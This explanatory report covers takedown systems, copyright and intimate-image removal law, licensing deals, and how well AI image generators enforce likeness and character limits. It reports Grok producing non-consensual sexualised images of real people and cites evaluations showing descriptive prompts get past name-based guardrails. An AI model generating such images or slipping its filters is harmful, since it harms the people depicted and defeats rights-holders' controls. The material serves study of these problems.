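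A questionable request doesn't necessarily lead to a wrongful removal, because Google can refuse it. Google reported removing 97% of the search results named in copyright requests in the second half of 2011. If it treated questionable requests like the others, nearly all of them succeeded, but it may well have refused some of the worst. An older study by Urban and Laura Quilter provides more direct evidence of wrongful removals, because it covered only requests that Google had granted. In 31% of them, the copyright claim had significant problems, and 55% involved disputes between competitors, according to a survey of removal research by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society.

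The 2016 team found no counter-notices in either sample, so a low number of disputes is weak evidence of how many removals were correct. Google helped pay for the work, although the researchers say it neither directed their approach nor saw the results before publication. The requests are also more than ten years old, and the software used to send and answer them has changed since.

### Complaints about books that nobody owns

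Researchers can identify wrongful removals without dispute by sending complaints they know to be false. In the early 2000s Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung, working with an Oxford media law programme, posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which was published in 1859 and is out of copyright. They complained about it under other names to one internet provider in Britain and one in the United States. The British provider removed the text without question. The American provider asked the complainant to make the formal statements that the DMCA requires, including one under penalty of perjury.

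Sjoera Nas of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, ran a larger version in 2004. The group posted a famous 19th-century political essay, also long out of copyright, through ten Dutch providers and sent each a false infringement notice. Seven removed it. In India, Rishabh Dara sent several companies increasingly unreasonable takedown requests. Some removed material in response to clearly invalid claims, and some removed material he hadn't complained about.

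These tests are small and old, and a provider that hosts a customer's page for a few euros a month has less reason to investigate than YouTube does. But each complaint would have failed a quick check, such as looking up when Mill died. A false claim to own an obscure cartoon raccoon would be much harder to spot. The American provider's response suggests that even a modest formality helps, because the complainant must either put a false statement in writing or give up.

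Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren (2018) found a different kind of misuse when they examined 9,890 addresses on Israel's .il domain that people had asked Google to remove under US copyright law. About 66% of the requests had nothing to do with copyright. Most of those came from a single sender and concerned damage to someone's reputation. Among the real copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringement and only 5% targeted uses that were probably lawful. The main problem in this sample was therefore the use of the procedure for complaints unrelated to copyright.

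### Whether people challenge a wrong removal

Jon Penney (2019) asked 1,296 people to imagine receiving a removal notice, or hearing that a friend had received one. Only 34% said they would challenge a removal they thought was mistaken, and women were less willing than men. About 72% said they would be less likely to share things they had made themselves. People often misjudge how they would react, though. Other researchers measured real behaviour on Twitter and found that nearly 10,000 accounts posted 3.2% fewer tweets after a copyright complaint, a much smaller change than the survey answers suggest.

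French internet users seem more willing to challenge blocks. In a 2020 report for the French culture ministry, 58% of those who had had an upload blocked said they had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. But these users had a real video to recover, and they may have been able to object to the platform without agreeing that a film studio could sue them. The successful challenges show that some blocks were wrong, but not how often, because people mostly challenge the blocks they expect to overturn.

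Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested in a laboratory experiment whether a better appeals process would reduce over-removal. In their scheme, a creator who thinks a removal was wrong pays a deposit and takes the case to an independent body. If she wins, she gets her deposit back and the platform pays. A wrong removal then costs the platform money, which it normally doesn't under the DMCA. With this scheme, platforms were less inclined to remove everything that drew a complaint, more creators took part, and significantly more cases ended correctly.

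The scheme depends on creators appealing, and people who have lost a ten-second joke are less likely to do so than participants in a laboratory experiment. The EU's Digital Services Act has since created a similar system, in which users can take disputes to certified outside bodies. The platform pays the fees if the user wins, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

### Intimate images that stay online

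When someone tries to get a sexual image of herself removed, the usual failure is that it stays online. Before 2026, American victims had no federal right to demand removal, so some used copyright law instead. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked 70,502 web addresses reported this way. Only 4% of the pages were gone from their hosts within 48 hours, and more than half were still there after 60 days. Google removed them from its search results somewhat faster.

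Most of these complaints came from performers whose paid material other people had copied, so the results are weaker evidence about former partners who post private photos. The sites reported most often in the non-commercial cases were small, and a law that big companies obey may not affect them much. Copyright owners told Urban and colleagues about the same problem with piracy sites based abroad, which ignore American notices.

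Copyright also fits these cases badly. It normally belongs to whoever took the picture, who may be the abuser. A woman might own the copyright in a selfie that a stranger turned into a fake nude, but not in a holiday photo that her friend took. A takedown notice also requires her name and contact details, which the host may pass to the person who posted the image.

Copyright takedown is still sometimes more effective than a platform's own reporting process. In an audit of X, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images of people who don't exist and reported them in the name of the people shown, half as copyright infringement and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours. In three weeks it removed none of the others, and the accounts that had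 posted them faced no consequences.

The study tested only one platform, X, in 2024, and the team deliberately kept the posts' audience small. But both groups contained the same kind of images, so X could have acted on all 50. Qiwei Li, the lead researcher, concluded that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn’t," according to Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*.

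Even a quick removal may not last. A DMCA notice covers only the copies it identifies, so the victim has to report the same image again when someone reposts it. Many platforms now compute a digital fingerprint, or hash, of a reported image and block uploads that match it. This catches exact copies and some altered ones, but people can often get around it by editing the image. A newly generated image of the victim won't match.

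Grok kept generating sexualised pictures of real people on X after the company tightened its limits in January 2026. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had generated an image in about 50,000 of them, and roughly 3% of those images were sexualised pictures of a real person without consent. The rate didn't fall over the five weeks. Nearly 86% of the conversations targeted a single person, and private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets.

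The team first had an AI model sort the conversations, and it flagged 2,643. After people checked its work, the estimate fell to about 1,500. A platform that removed everything such a model flagged would have taken down many images that didn't qualify. The team could not retrieve some of the images, though, and X may have removed those because they were abusive.

### Why missed harm is harder to count

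Most research on takedowns has looked for over-removal, partly because data on copyright notices are easier to get. Google and other companies have shared millions of these notices with Lumen, a Harvard archive open to researchers. No comparable archive exists for complaints about intimate images, which often contain the victim's name and the picture's web address. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society adds that many of the studies came from academics and advocates with a particular interest in free expression, and it hopes for more work from researchers with other priorities.

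Studying missed harm also raises ethical problems. Someone has to look for an abusive picture to check whether a host has removed it, and a researcher can't ethically post one of a real person as a test. Li's team avoided this by using images of invented people. It is also hard to count the victims who never complained because they didn't know about the picture or had given up. The shortage of studies is therefore not evidence that hosts miss less than they wrongly remove.

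### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The law made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

If a stranger posts a fake nude of the dental nurse, she can send the platform a signed request with enough information to find the image, a brief statement that she didn't consent, and her contact details. She doesn't need to own the copyright. Within 48 hours, the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that what counts as reasonable is unclear. A platform that fails to comply can owe $53,088 per violation.

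The act covers services that mainly host users' posts, and any service that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images. Its definition excludes bikini and lingerie pictures, even humiliating ones, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* explains. That matters for Grok, because fewer than half of the abusive requests that Fontana and colleagues studied asked it to remove clothing or increase nudity.

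### Fears of abuse

The act gives platforms an even stronger reason to remove material than the DMCA does. The person who posted an image has no right to appeal its removal or get it restored, and the act sets no penalty for bad-faith requests. The law firm Proskauer explains that platforms are not liable for removing lawful material in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries most about trans people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech that the administration dislikes. Trump had told Congress that he would use the bill for himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

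These are predictions, and the act is narrower than the NO FAKES bill that many of the same groups oppose. A satirical video of Trump in a lifeboat isn't an intimate image, so a request to remove it under the act would fail if anyone checked. But a platform that has 48 hours to act and risks a large fine may not check. Platforms also often can't tell from a picture whether an adult performer agreed to its publication. An article in Tech Policy Press warned that abusive requests could damage trust in the act as a remedy for real victims.

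Pfefferkorn also saw the benefits. Victims she had studied feared that employers or others who looked them up online would find the images. A rule that removes the images and keeps them offline could ease that fear.

### Enforcement since May 2026

A week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to remind 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the duty (FTC, 2026). Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms and found a way to report sexual deepfakes on all but Apple. Some of the reporting channels were hard to find, and Bluesky's seemed to require an account. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that advocates still couldn't see how platforms decided what to remove and worried that too many posts were staying up.

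On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude. The letters, which weren't formal findings, said the companies appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. In September the FTC was still telling the public how to report platforms that missed the 48-hour limit, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC doesn't yet seem to have sued or settled with any platform under the removal duty.

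Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that in September 2026 James Strahler became the first person sentenced under the act and got 15 years. His crimes also included threats of violence against numerous victims, so the sentence doesn't show what someone would get for posting one fake image.

The act doesn't require platforms to publish statistics. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026), released six weeks after the deadline, covers the second half of 2025. Until platforms report how many requests they received and granted, and how many removals they later reversed, outsiders can't tell whether the act has mostly helped victims or mostly produced over-removal.

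The best available study of the law's effect predates the platform duty. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three sites after the House passed the bill in April 2025 and MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed a week later. It compares the sites' deepfake sections with their other pornographic sections. On one site, the deepfake section gained about 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted. All three saw some increase, and the study found no evidence that any of them was removing material.

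People seem to have moved to other sites instead of stopping. But the effects of the vote and the closure can't be separated in this study, and on one site the rise began before either. The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to comply.

### One video or every future video

A copyright complaint or a TAKE IT DOWN request removes something that already exists, whereas a generator's opt-out blocks pictures that nobody has made yet, so blocking too much or too little has much larger effects.

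Suppose a stranger falsely claims to own the raccoon from the 1965 comic strip. If he sends a notice to a host, one fan loses one drawing, and she knows about it and can object. If he sends the same claim to a company that runs a generator and the company believes him, none of its users can generate the raccoon. They see only a refusal, with no removed drawing to restore and no complainant to answer. A company therefore has more reason to check a request to block a character or a politician than a host has to check a complaint about one video. It could also publish the names of blocked characters so that people could point out mistakes.

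A justified objection to a generator can also do much more good than a report about one image. The dental nurse could report an image on X, see it removed the same day, and find a slightly different one an hour later. If the generator reliably recognised her face, a single objection would stop it from making more images of her. The objection would have no effect on other generators or on people who run their own models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. Of the more than 2,000 models examined closely, 96% targeted women.

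The error rates from Google don't apply directly to opt-out forms. Most of the web search requests came from software hunting for pirated copies, while an opt-out form mostly attracts people and companies objecting on their own behalf. The image search sample is more comparable, but one person sent more than half of it. A few determined people still seem likely to send a large share of the bad complaints, as happened with both the image search and the Israeli requests. Companies will probably also feel pressure to accept objections if they can owe money for ignoring one but lose nothing by accepting a false one.

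Hosts and generators also differ legally. The DMCA protects a host because its users supplied the material. If courts decide that OpenAI itself makes a SpongeBob clip that a user requests, deleting the clip after Paramount complains would not excuse the company for making it.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies only partly to generators. The FTC treated the nudify companies as covered platforms because it believed that non-consensual images appeared on their sites. If a generator delivers an image privately to one user, the victim may never see anything to report. Even a covered site has to remove only the reported image and identical copies. The removal duty doesn't require the company to refuse when the same user asks for another image.

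## Whether rights-holders block, license or tolerate

Someone whose character or face appears in an unapproved video can have it removed, ask for money or leave it alone. Supporters of opt-out expect many rights-holders to welcome new uses once they see them, while supporters of opt-in expect them to refuse or ask for payment. Rights-holders have responded in all of these ways, and their choice seems to depend heavily on whether anyone offers them a way to get paid.

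### Content ID

The largest record of owners' choices comes from YouTube. Its Content ID system, launched in 2007, compares uploads with recordings and films that owners have supplied. US takedown law lets an owner demand removal, but Content ID also lets the owner keep a video up and earn money from it. YouTube's *How Content ID works* describes the basic procedure. Suppose a teenager uses a record label's song in a video of her dog:

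1. The label has already given YouTube a copy of the recording and chosen what should happen to matches. It can block them, run adverts on them or simply track how many people watch, and it can choose differently for each country.
2. YouTube scans the teenager's video when she uploads it, finds the song and files a claim.
3. The label's choice takes effect. If it chose adverts, the video stays up and the label collects the advertising money, sometimes sharing it with the uploader.
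4. If the teenager thinks the claim is wrong, she can dispute it. The label then has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or request removal, and the claim expires if the label doesn't answer, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*.
5. If the label upholds the claim, she can appeal. If neither side gives in, YouTube eventually restores the video and the label has to go to court.

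YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Rights-holders chose to make money from more than 90% of them, about the same share as in the second half of 2023. By the end of 2024 they had earned over $12 billion this way.

Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims in 2025, 0.51% of all claims, and won 67% of those disputes. Uploaders who lost and appealed won 75% of their appeals. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the owner's next step was to sue, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

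As with takedown notices, a low number of disputes doesn't necessarily mean that mistakes are rare. EFF argues that creators fear losing their channels if they dispute a claim. The high success rate of disputes doesn't show that two-thirds of the disputed claims were wrong, because an uploader also wins when the owner doesn't reply in time.

### The few thousand owners behind the figures

To qualify for Content ID, an owner must hold exclusive rights to a large body of original material that people often upload to YouTube. Most owners who qualify are record labels, film studios and the societies that collect royalties for musicians. In 2025 YouTube had approved 7,626 owners, of whom 4,454 used the system. They made 99.48% of all copyright claims and removal requests on the site, an average of about 560,000 claims each.

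The 90% figure describes a few thousand large owners, and it counts claims rather than owners, so a label that runs adverts on ten million videos affects it more than a studio that blocks a hundred thousand film clips. Music probably raises the figure, since making money is the most common choice for music claims, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. The remaining tenth could still be as many as 250 million claims in a year on which owners blocked the video or only tracked it.

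Smaller owners mostly used other tools. In 2025, 295,531 of them requested removals through a web form, and 173,338 used a tool that looks for copies of their videos. Neither tool pays them. A web-comic artist who finds her strip in someone's video can ask YouTube to remove it or tolerate it, unless she hires a company with Content ID access and gives it a share of the money. If she chooses removal, it may be more because the tools don't pay her than because she wants the video taken down.

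The large owners are also less enthusiastic about their choices than they look. Music companies have complained that platforms leave them with poor alternatives, because takedowns don't keep copies offline and lawsuits are slow and expensive. On that view, a label accepts advertising money from videos because it can't prevent them.

YouTube doesn't offer the same choice for faces. A likeness claim can block a video but can't give the person a share of its revenue (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). Uploaders can respond that they had explicit consent, that the video is parody or in the public interest, that it isn't AI-made, or that the person doesn't appear in it. In December 2026 YouTube began extending detection to singing voices. Artists who take part can request removal or leave the imitation up (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting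 and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). Because these rules don't offer payment, singers' choices can't show how many would have preferred it.

### Which parodies the music industry removed

Rights-holders' actions can differ from what they tell lawmakers. When the British government was considering a copyright exception for parody around 2012, some music companies objected. Publishers argued that parodies would damage the integrity of songs and cost them licence fees. If those were their main worries, owners should have targeted the harshest parodies and the most popular ones.

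In *This Video is Unavailable*, Erickson and Kretschmer (2018) studied whether parody videos stayed on YouTube. They took the 343 most popular songs in Britain over the year before January 2012, found 8,299 YouTube parodies of them and drew a random sample of 1,839. Coders recorded each video's quality, type of joke and how much of the original it used. The researchers checked the videos' availability in January 2013 and again in December 2016.

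By the end of the study, 606 videos, or 32.9%, had disappeared for copyright reasons, 265 of them in the first year. Another 145 had disappeared for other reasons, probably because the uploader deleted them. The true removal rate is probably higher, because the sample left out any parody that owners had removed before January 2012. The researchers checked from Britain, so the count includes videos that owners had blocked there but not elsewhere.

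The pattern of removals didn't match the industry's arguments. Parodies that were better made or had more views were less likely to disappear, and the original song's sales made no clear difference. Parodies that harshly criticised the song or its singer seemed more likely to survive than videos labelled as parody that had no obvious target, which may often have been plain copies or karaoke versions.

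Using the original recording raised a parody's risk of removal by about 24%. Parodies of rock songs had a 44% lower risk than parodies of pop songs, and parodies of songs by American artists had a 28% lower risk than others. The lower risk for American songs might be due to fair use, which Britain doesn't have, or to a more relaxed music industry.

Popular parodies may have survived because owners were earning advertising money from them through Content ID. Skilled parodists also tend to record their own version of the music, which is harder for software to match. Or labels may have been removing amateurish videos that made a song look bad. The study can't separate these explanations, and its percentages don't apply to generated video because it covers only music parodies from more than a decade ago. But it gives some reason to doubt that owners would use an opt-out mainly against the videos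 that hurt them most. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) concluded from it that lawmakers should be cautious about requiring platforms to filter uploads.

### Old songs that found a market

The law professor Paul Heald studied a case in which uploading first and asking later seems to have worked well. He searched YouTube for 90 songs that had reached number one in the United States, France or Brazil between 1930 and 1960. According to Copyright Evidence's *Heald (2015)*, people who didn't own the songs had uploaded 95% of them. Copyright owners were making money from 73% of the infringing uploads of American songs.

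Heald's explanation is that YouTube reduces the work of negotiating permission. Otherwise, someone who wants to share a 1938 dance record would have to find and persuade the owners of both the song and the recording, which is far too much work for a video that a few hundred people will watch. On YouTube, she uploads it, the software finds the owner, and the owner picks a setting. Techdirt's *Study Shows How Notice-And-Takedown Reduces Transaction Costs In Making Works Legally Available* quotes Heald's conclusion that Congress should keep the rules that make this possible, because they partly solve the problem of "disappearing works".

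Heald also searched for 385 popular American songs from 1919 to 1926. Songs still in copyright were slightly easier to find than songs in the public domain, at 77% against 70%, so copyright evidently didn't keep old music off the site.

This is good evidence for opt-out where a system can identify the owner and pay them. Opt-out worked less well where rights were divided. Most of the uploads that earned owners nothing were clips from films or television, possibly because one company owned the song and another owned the pictures. French and Brazilian owners were also less keen to make money from their songs. Content ID detects copies of files that owners have supplied, so it may miss a newly generated clip of SpongeBob.

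### Fan comics in Japan

In *Tolerated Use*, Wu (2008) used the title phrase for infringement that owners know about and leave alone. An owner may decide that suing would cost too much or annoy loyal fans, or that the use helps to sell the original. Wu thought a system was emerging in which owners opt in to enforcing their copyright after somebody has used the work. He called this "opt-in", but in the usual terms it is an opt-out default. He also proposed a "copyright no action policy", in which an owner tells fans which uses it won't act against.

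Rights-holders tolerate fan fiction on a large scale. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who works with the Organization for Transformative Works, told the US Senate that its archive, which then held more than four million works, received less than one copyright notice a month, and that most of the notices were invalid. The archive is nonprofit and mostly hosts written stories, which are harder to mistake for an official product than a cartoon is.

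For decades, Japanese publishers have usually tolerated amateurs selling comics that use characters from famous manga without permission. Hundreds of thousands of people attend Comic Market, a fair held in Tokyo twice a year, where amateurs sell comics they have drawn and printed themselves, called *dōjinshi*. Many of these use manga characters without permission. Publishers allow it partly because the buyers are their most devoted readers and some of the amateurs become professionals.

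Toleration has limits, though. In 2005 an amateur artist published his own ending to *Doraemon*, a children's series whose creator had died without finishing it. The comic closely resembled the original and sold about 13,000 copies. *Doraemon*'s publisher, Shogakukan, objected, and in 2007 the artist apologised and handed over some of the proceeds. In 2018 Japan let prosecutors pursue some copyright crimes without a complaint from the owner, but lawmakers left out fan comics, so owners could still choose whether to object.

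A few owners have put their toleration in writing. From 2013, manga artists could print a "dōjin mark" on their work to tell fans they may sell comics based on it at fan events. This is close to what Wu had in mind, but the permission covers only sales on the day of the event.

Japanese publishers had reasons to demand advance permission from OpenAI despite their tolerance of fan comics. An amateur at Comic Market draws a few dozen pages by hand and sells them to other fans, and a publisher can easily ask her to stop. Sora could make thousands of clips a day that looked like finished animation, and OpenAI hoped to earn money from them. If the publishers had accepted an opt-out, they would have given OpenAI permission to use their work until they cancelled it, rather than merely tolerating the use as they do with fans.

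### Disney opts out, then signs

Disney opted out of Sora 2 in October 2025. WME, one of Hollywood's biggest talent agencies, told OpenAI within days of the launch that all of its clients were opting out, whether or not the owners of the characters they had played did the same.

Sora's opt-in default for living people should already have covered WME's clients, except perhaps where a character had an actor's face. The agency-wide refusal is also weak evidence of what individual clients wanted. Some might have been happy to appear, as Jake Paul was, but WME's blanket request would have excluded them too.

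On 11 December 2025, about ten weeks after opting out, Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let users generate more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars in Sora and in ChatGPT's image tool. The licence included costumes, props, vehicles and settings, but not performers' faces or voices. It therefore covered animated, masked and creature characters, such as Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader, and avoided the problem of characters like Walter White, who have an actor's face. Disney also planned to show a selection of users' videos on Disney+.

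Disney would license its characters to OpenAI and also invest $1 billion in the company. It would receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later, and it planned to use OpenAI's products in its own business. Because Disney was buying a stake in the company that would use its characters, a price for the characters cannot be worked out from the deal.

Disney's deal with OpenAI ended before any money had changed hands, when OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026. Nobody learned whether fans would make videos that Disney liked, or whether Disney would have renewed.

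Disney was willing to license its characters on its own terms, but it took action against companies that used them without a license. When it announced the OpenAI deal, it was still suing Midjourney, and at about the same time it sent Google a letter demanding that Google stop infringing its copyrights with AI.

### Record labels and famous voices

Record companies first sued AI music services, then began licensing music to them. In June 2024 the three biggest labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written requests. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. The settlements included licences for new versions of the services. Udio also stopped letting users download their songs, so that music made on its service would stay there.

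The labels treated songs and singers differently. Warner could license the recordings it controlled, but it said that its artists could decide whether Suno's new service used their names, voices and likenesses. Users could imitate a singer only if that singer had agreed.

Some performers sell this permission directly. In November 2025 the voice-generation company ElevenLabs opened a marketplace where businesses can ask to use famous voices. Michael Caine signed up, as did the estates of several dead performers. A buyer has to request a particular use, and the owner of the voice can refuse. This is an opt-in default, and it suits film narration or audiobooks better than a ten-second joke.

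Licences of this kind don't show that opt-in leads to deals for everyone. A company has reason to negotiate for Caine's voice, but it is unlikely to negotiate with an unknown voice actor whom it could quickly replace with another.

### Selling an ordinary face

People who are not famous sell their likenesses, usually for a small fixed fee. The trade is well developed in China, where companies make digital copies of presenters that can host online shopping broadcasts all night. By 2023 the Nanjing company Silicon Intelligence could make a basic copy from about a minute of video for roughly 8,000 yuan ($1,100). The customer pays this price for the copy, and the presenter's fee is negotiated separately.

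Top presenters can do very well in this market. In June 2025 a digital version of Luo Yonghao, a well-known Chinese entrepreneur and salesman, sold goods worth about 55 million yuan ($7.6 million) in a single broadcast of more than six hours. A shop assistant whose employer asks her to record a minute of video is in a much weaker position. If her contract doesn't say what happens when she leaves, her employer may keep using her face to sell its products.

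A Chinese voice actor recorded audiobooks for a company, which passed the recordings to a software firm. The firm used them to build a product that could read any text in her voice. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), holding that owning the recordings didn't give the company the right to let others make an AI version of her voice.

China's Civil Code gives people who license their portraits some protection. Courts must resolve disputes over an unclear term in the person's favour. If the contract sets no clear end date, either side can cancel with reasonable notice. The person portrayed can also end a fixed-term contract for a good reason, but may have to pay for the losses this causes. These rules also apply broadly to voices. They partly address the concern that people will sign away control of their likenesses, but only for those who know the rules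 and can afford to use them.

Prices elsewhere are similar. The New York actor Adam Coy licensed his face and voice to an avatar company for a year for $1,000, and his partner's mother later found videos in which his likeness claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. The British actor Connor Yeates got about £4,000 for three years from Synthesia, a London company that makes video presenters. Someone used his avatar to promote Ibrahim Traoré, who had taken power in Burkina Faso in a coup. Both men had agreed to be depicted, so an opt-in default would not have prevented these videos. A fixed fee also pays the same amount however many people see the video.

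### What brings companies to the table

Lawsuits can also lead to licences, whatever the default. Suno and Udio promised neither opt-in nor opt-out, and Universal and Warner got their agreements by suing. Content ID also began under legal pressure. Viacom, which owned MTV and Nickelodeon, sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007, the year the system started. Erickson and Kretschmer attribute YouTube's filtering tools to conflict with owners, even though courts in the US and Europe mostly found that the company wasn't liable for what its users uploaded. An owner may therefore not need to win a lawsuit if the risk of losing makes a platform willing to pay.

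Private agreements of this kind are hard to judge from outside. In *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, Sag (2017) calls arrangements that go further than the takedown law requires "DMCA-plus" agreements. He notes that there is no easy way to weigh the lawful expression that takedown rules enable against what their misuse suppresses. A deal can satisfy YouTube and a record label while giving uploaders no say.

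It is harder to tell whether the opt-in default led to Disney's license. Altman had promised opt-in control for characters before Disney signed, so Disney no longer had to spend effort policing Sora. But Disney was also suing Midjourney, and OpenAI would have known that it might be next. Either the promise or the threat of a lawsuit could have been enough to secure a deal with a company of Disney's size. The default probably changed the starting point, since OpenAI couldn't offer Disney's characters while it waited for an answer.

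A rights-holder's size makes its threats believable. It also determines who can use the resulting tools, because owners who negotiate or sue tend to get systems built for their own needs. The Seedance agreement, which ByteDance reached with the big studios' trade group, seems to follow this pattern.

The default matters much more to the web-comic artist than to Disney. She can't credibly threaten to sue, and a company gains too little from her characters to negotiate for them one by one. Even under an opt-in default, she won't get a deal unless a royalty society or a cheap automatic licence can handle thousands of small owners at once.

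## How well models can enforce either default

Neither default protects someone whose likeness the system fails to detect. If the dental nurse has opted out, the generator has to recognise her face in a photo that a stranger uploads. If the default is opt-in and she has said nothing, it has to detect that the photo shows a real person who hasn't agreed. Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos under an opt-in default because OpenAI's filters missed the videos.

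### Where a guardrail can stop a picture

ChatGPT Images 2.0 checks the written request, any photo the user uploads and the finished picture. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), a safety report from April, it checks the request with classifiers, which are programs trained to sort material into categories. It checks both images with a separate model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies. If a stranger uploads the nurse's photo and asks for a beer advert, that model reads the request together with the photo, then examines the advert before the user sees it.

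OpenAI tested a prompt check and an image check on 3,112 images made from requests designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke the rules. The prompt check caught 529 of them and the image check caught 598. Together they caught 658 and missed 27. The image check alone would have missed 87.

ChatGPT's slower "thinking" mode produced forbidden images in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22% in the standard mode, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a bad request into a harmless one. But the checks missed one in eight of the forbidden images it did make (58 of 464).

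These figures don't show how well OpenAI could enforce either default, because they pool every kind of forbidden picture, including violence and sexual content, with no separate result for likenesses or characters. Another test in the same document used 772 images, all about biological weapons risks. As with Sora's launch tests, a filter could get a perfect score and still let through an inoffensive portrait of a private person who never agreed to appear.

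OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) breaks the results down by policy but has no row for characters. It groups fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "Other", along with religious satire and attempts to bypass the filters. In that group, 2.08% of test prompts produced an unsafe image that passed the checks in Images 2.0, compared with 1.64% and 1.53% in the two new models. Neither difference was statistically significant.

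Regulators may eventually get better figures from X and xAI. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that the companies had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes. Both promised quarterly reports and annual independent audits. The commissioner reserved judgement on whether these would work, and it isn't clear how many of the results the public will see.

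### Fourteen models and 201 subjects

The best outside test of both likenesses and characters is Sony AI's *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026). It covered 201 subjects: celebrities, cartoon and manga characters, superheroes and villains, video game characters, and company logos. Each subject had nine prompts, three that named it and six that only described its appearance. In March 2026, the team gave all 1,809 prompts to 14 image models, 11 that ran on companies' servers and three that were free to download. They asked for two images per prompt unless the model refused.

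Each prompt could produce a refusal, a picture with a recognisable person, character or logo, or a picture without one. The team sorted the pictures with a detector, an AI model that can interpret images.

| Model | Requests refused | Requests that produced a recognisable subject |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
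| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Three Stability AI models, hosted by Amazon | 1% | 38–42% |
| Three downloadable models | 0% | 34–44% |

Models from the same company had similar refusal rates, which suggests the rate depends mostly on company policy. A low refusal rate doesn't always mean more recognisable subjects. DALL·E 3 refused about as often as Nano Banana but produced recognisable subjects less than half as often. OpenAI has said it rewrites prompts for DALL·E 3 partly to keep protected material out, so users may have received a generic superhero instead of a refusal.

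All 12 members of the team work for Sony AI or its parent company. Sony owns films, music and games, as well as Aloy, one of the game characters in the test, so it would benefit from stricter filters and from evidence that current ones are weak. The team tested whether companies blocked these subjects, but not whether they should have. A company with a licence for a character would therefore look lax, and a picture that the detector recognises isn't necessarily infringing.

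### Names are easier to block than descriptions

Averaged over all 14 models, about 50% of requests that named their subject produced a recognisable picture, as did 27–28% of requests that only described the subject. A list of forbidden names therefore can't enforce a rule by itself.

The three strictest models, from Amazon and Runway, refused about 80% of the prompts that named a subject, and most of the named prompts they didn't refuse were for logos. They refused far fewer of the prompts that described a subject without naming it. Hoag and colleagues think this pattern suggests that the companies block a list of names and also check the finished image, but the companies don't publish the details.

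Descriptions of superheroes and villains produced a recognisable character almost half the time, while descriptions of celebrities produced a recognisable celebrity only about 8% of the time. A few words about Wonder Woman's costume can identify her, but a description such as "short hair and a strong jaw" fits thousands of men. Some companies may also have removed celebrities from their training data or altered famous faces in the output.

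This result is encouraging for actors but doesn't help the dental nurse, because the test used only text prompts and a stranger who wants a picture of her would upload a photo. No comparable public test seems to exist for photos of private people.

The test covers small owners poorly too. Its less popular subjects came from a language model's list, so even they were famous enough for that model to name. The web-comic artist's characters and the 1965 raccoon would not have made the list. Refusals were only 1.2 times as common for the more popular subjects, but models produced recognisable pictures of them 1.7 times as often, perhaps because they appeared more often in the training data.

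CODA, the Japanese anti-piracy body, suspected that companies protect American works better than Japanese ones. The averages here don't support that, since models refused Western and East Asian subjects at similar rates and drew them recognisably about equally often. But these groups include celebrities and logos as well as characters, and CODA may have been looking at different services.

### How far to trust the detector

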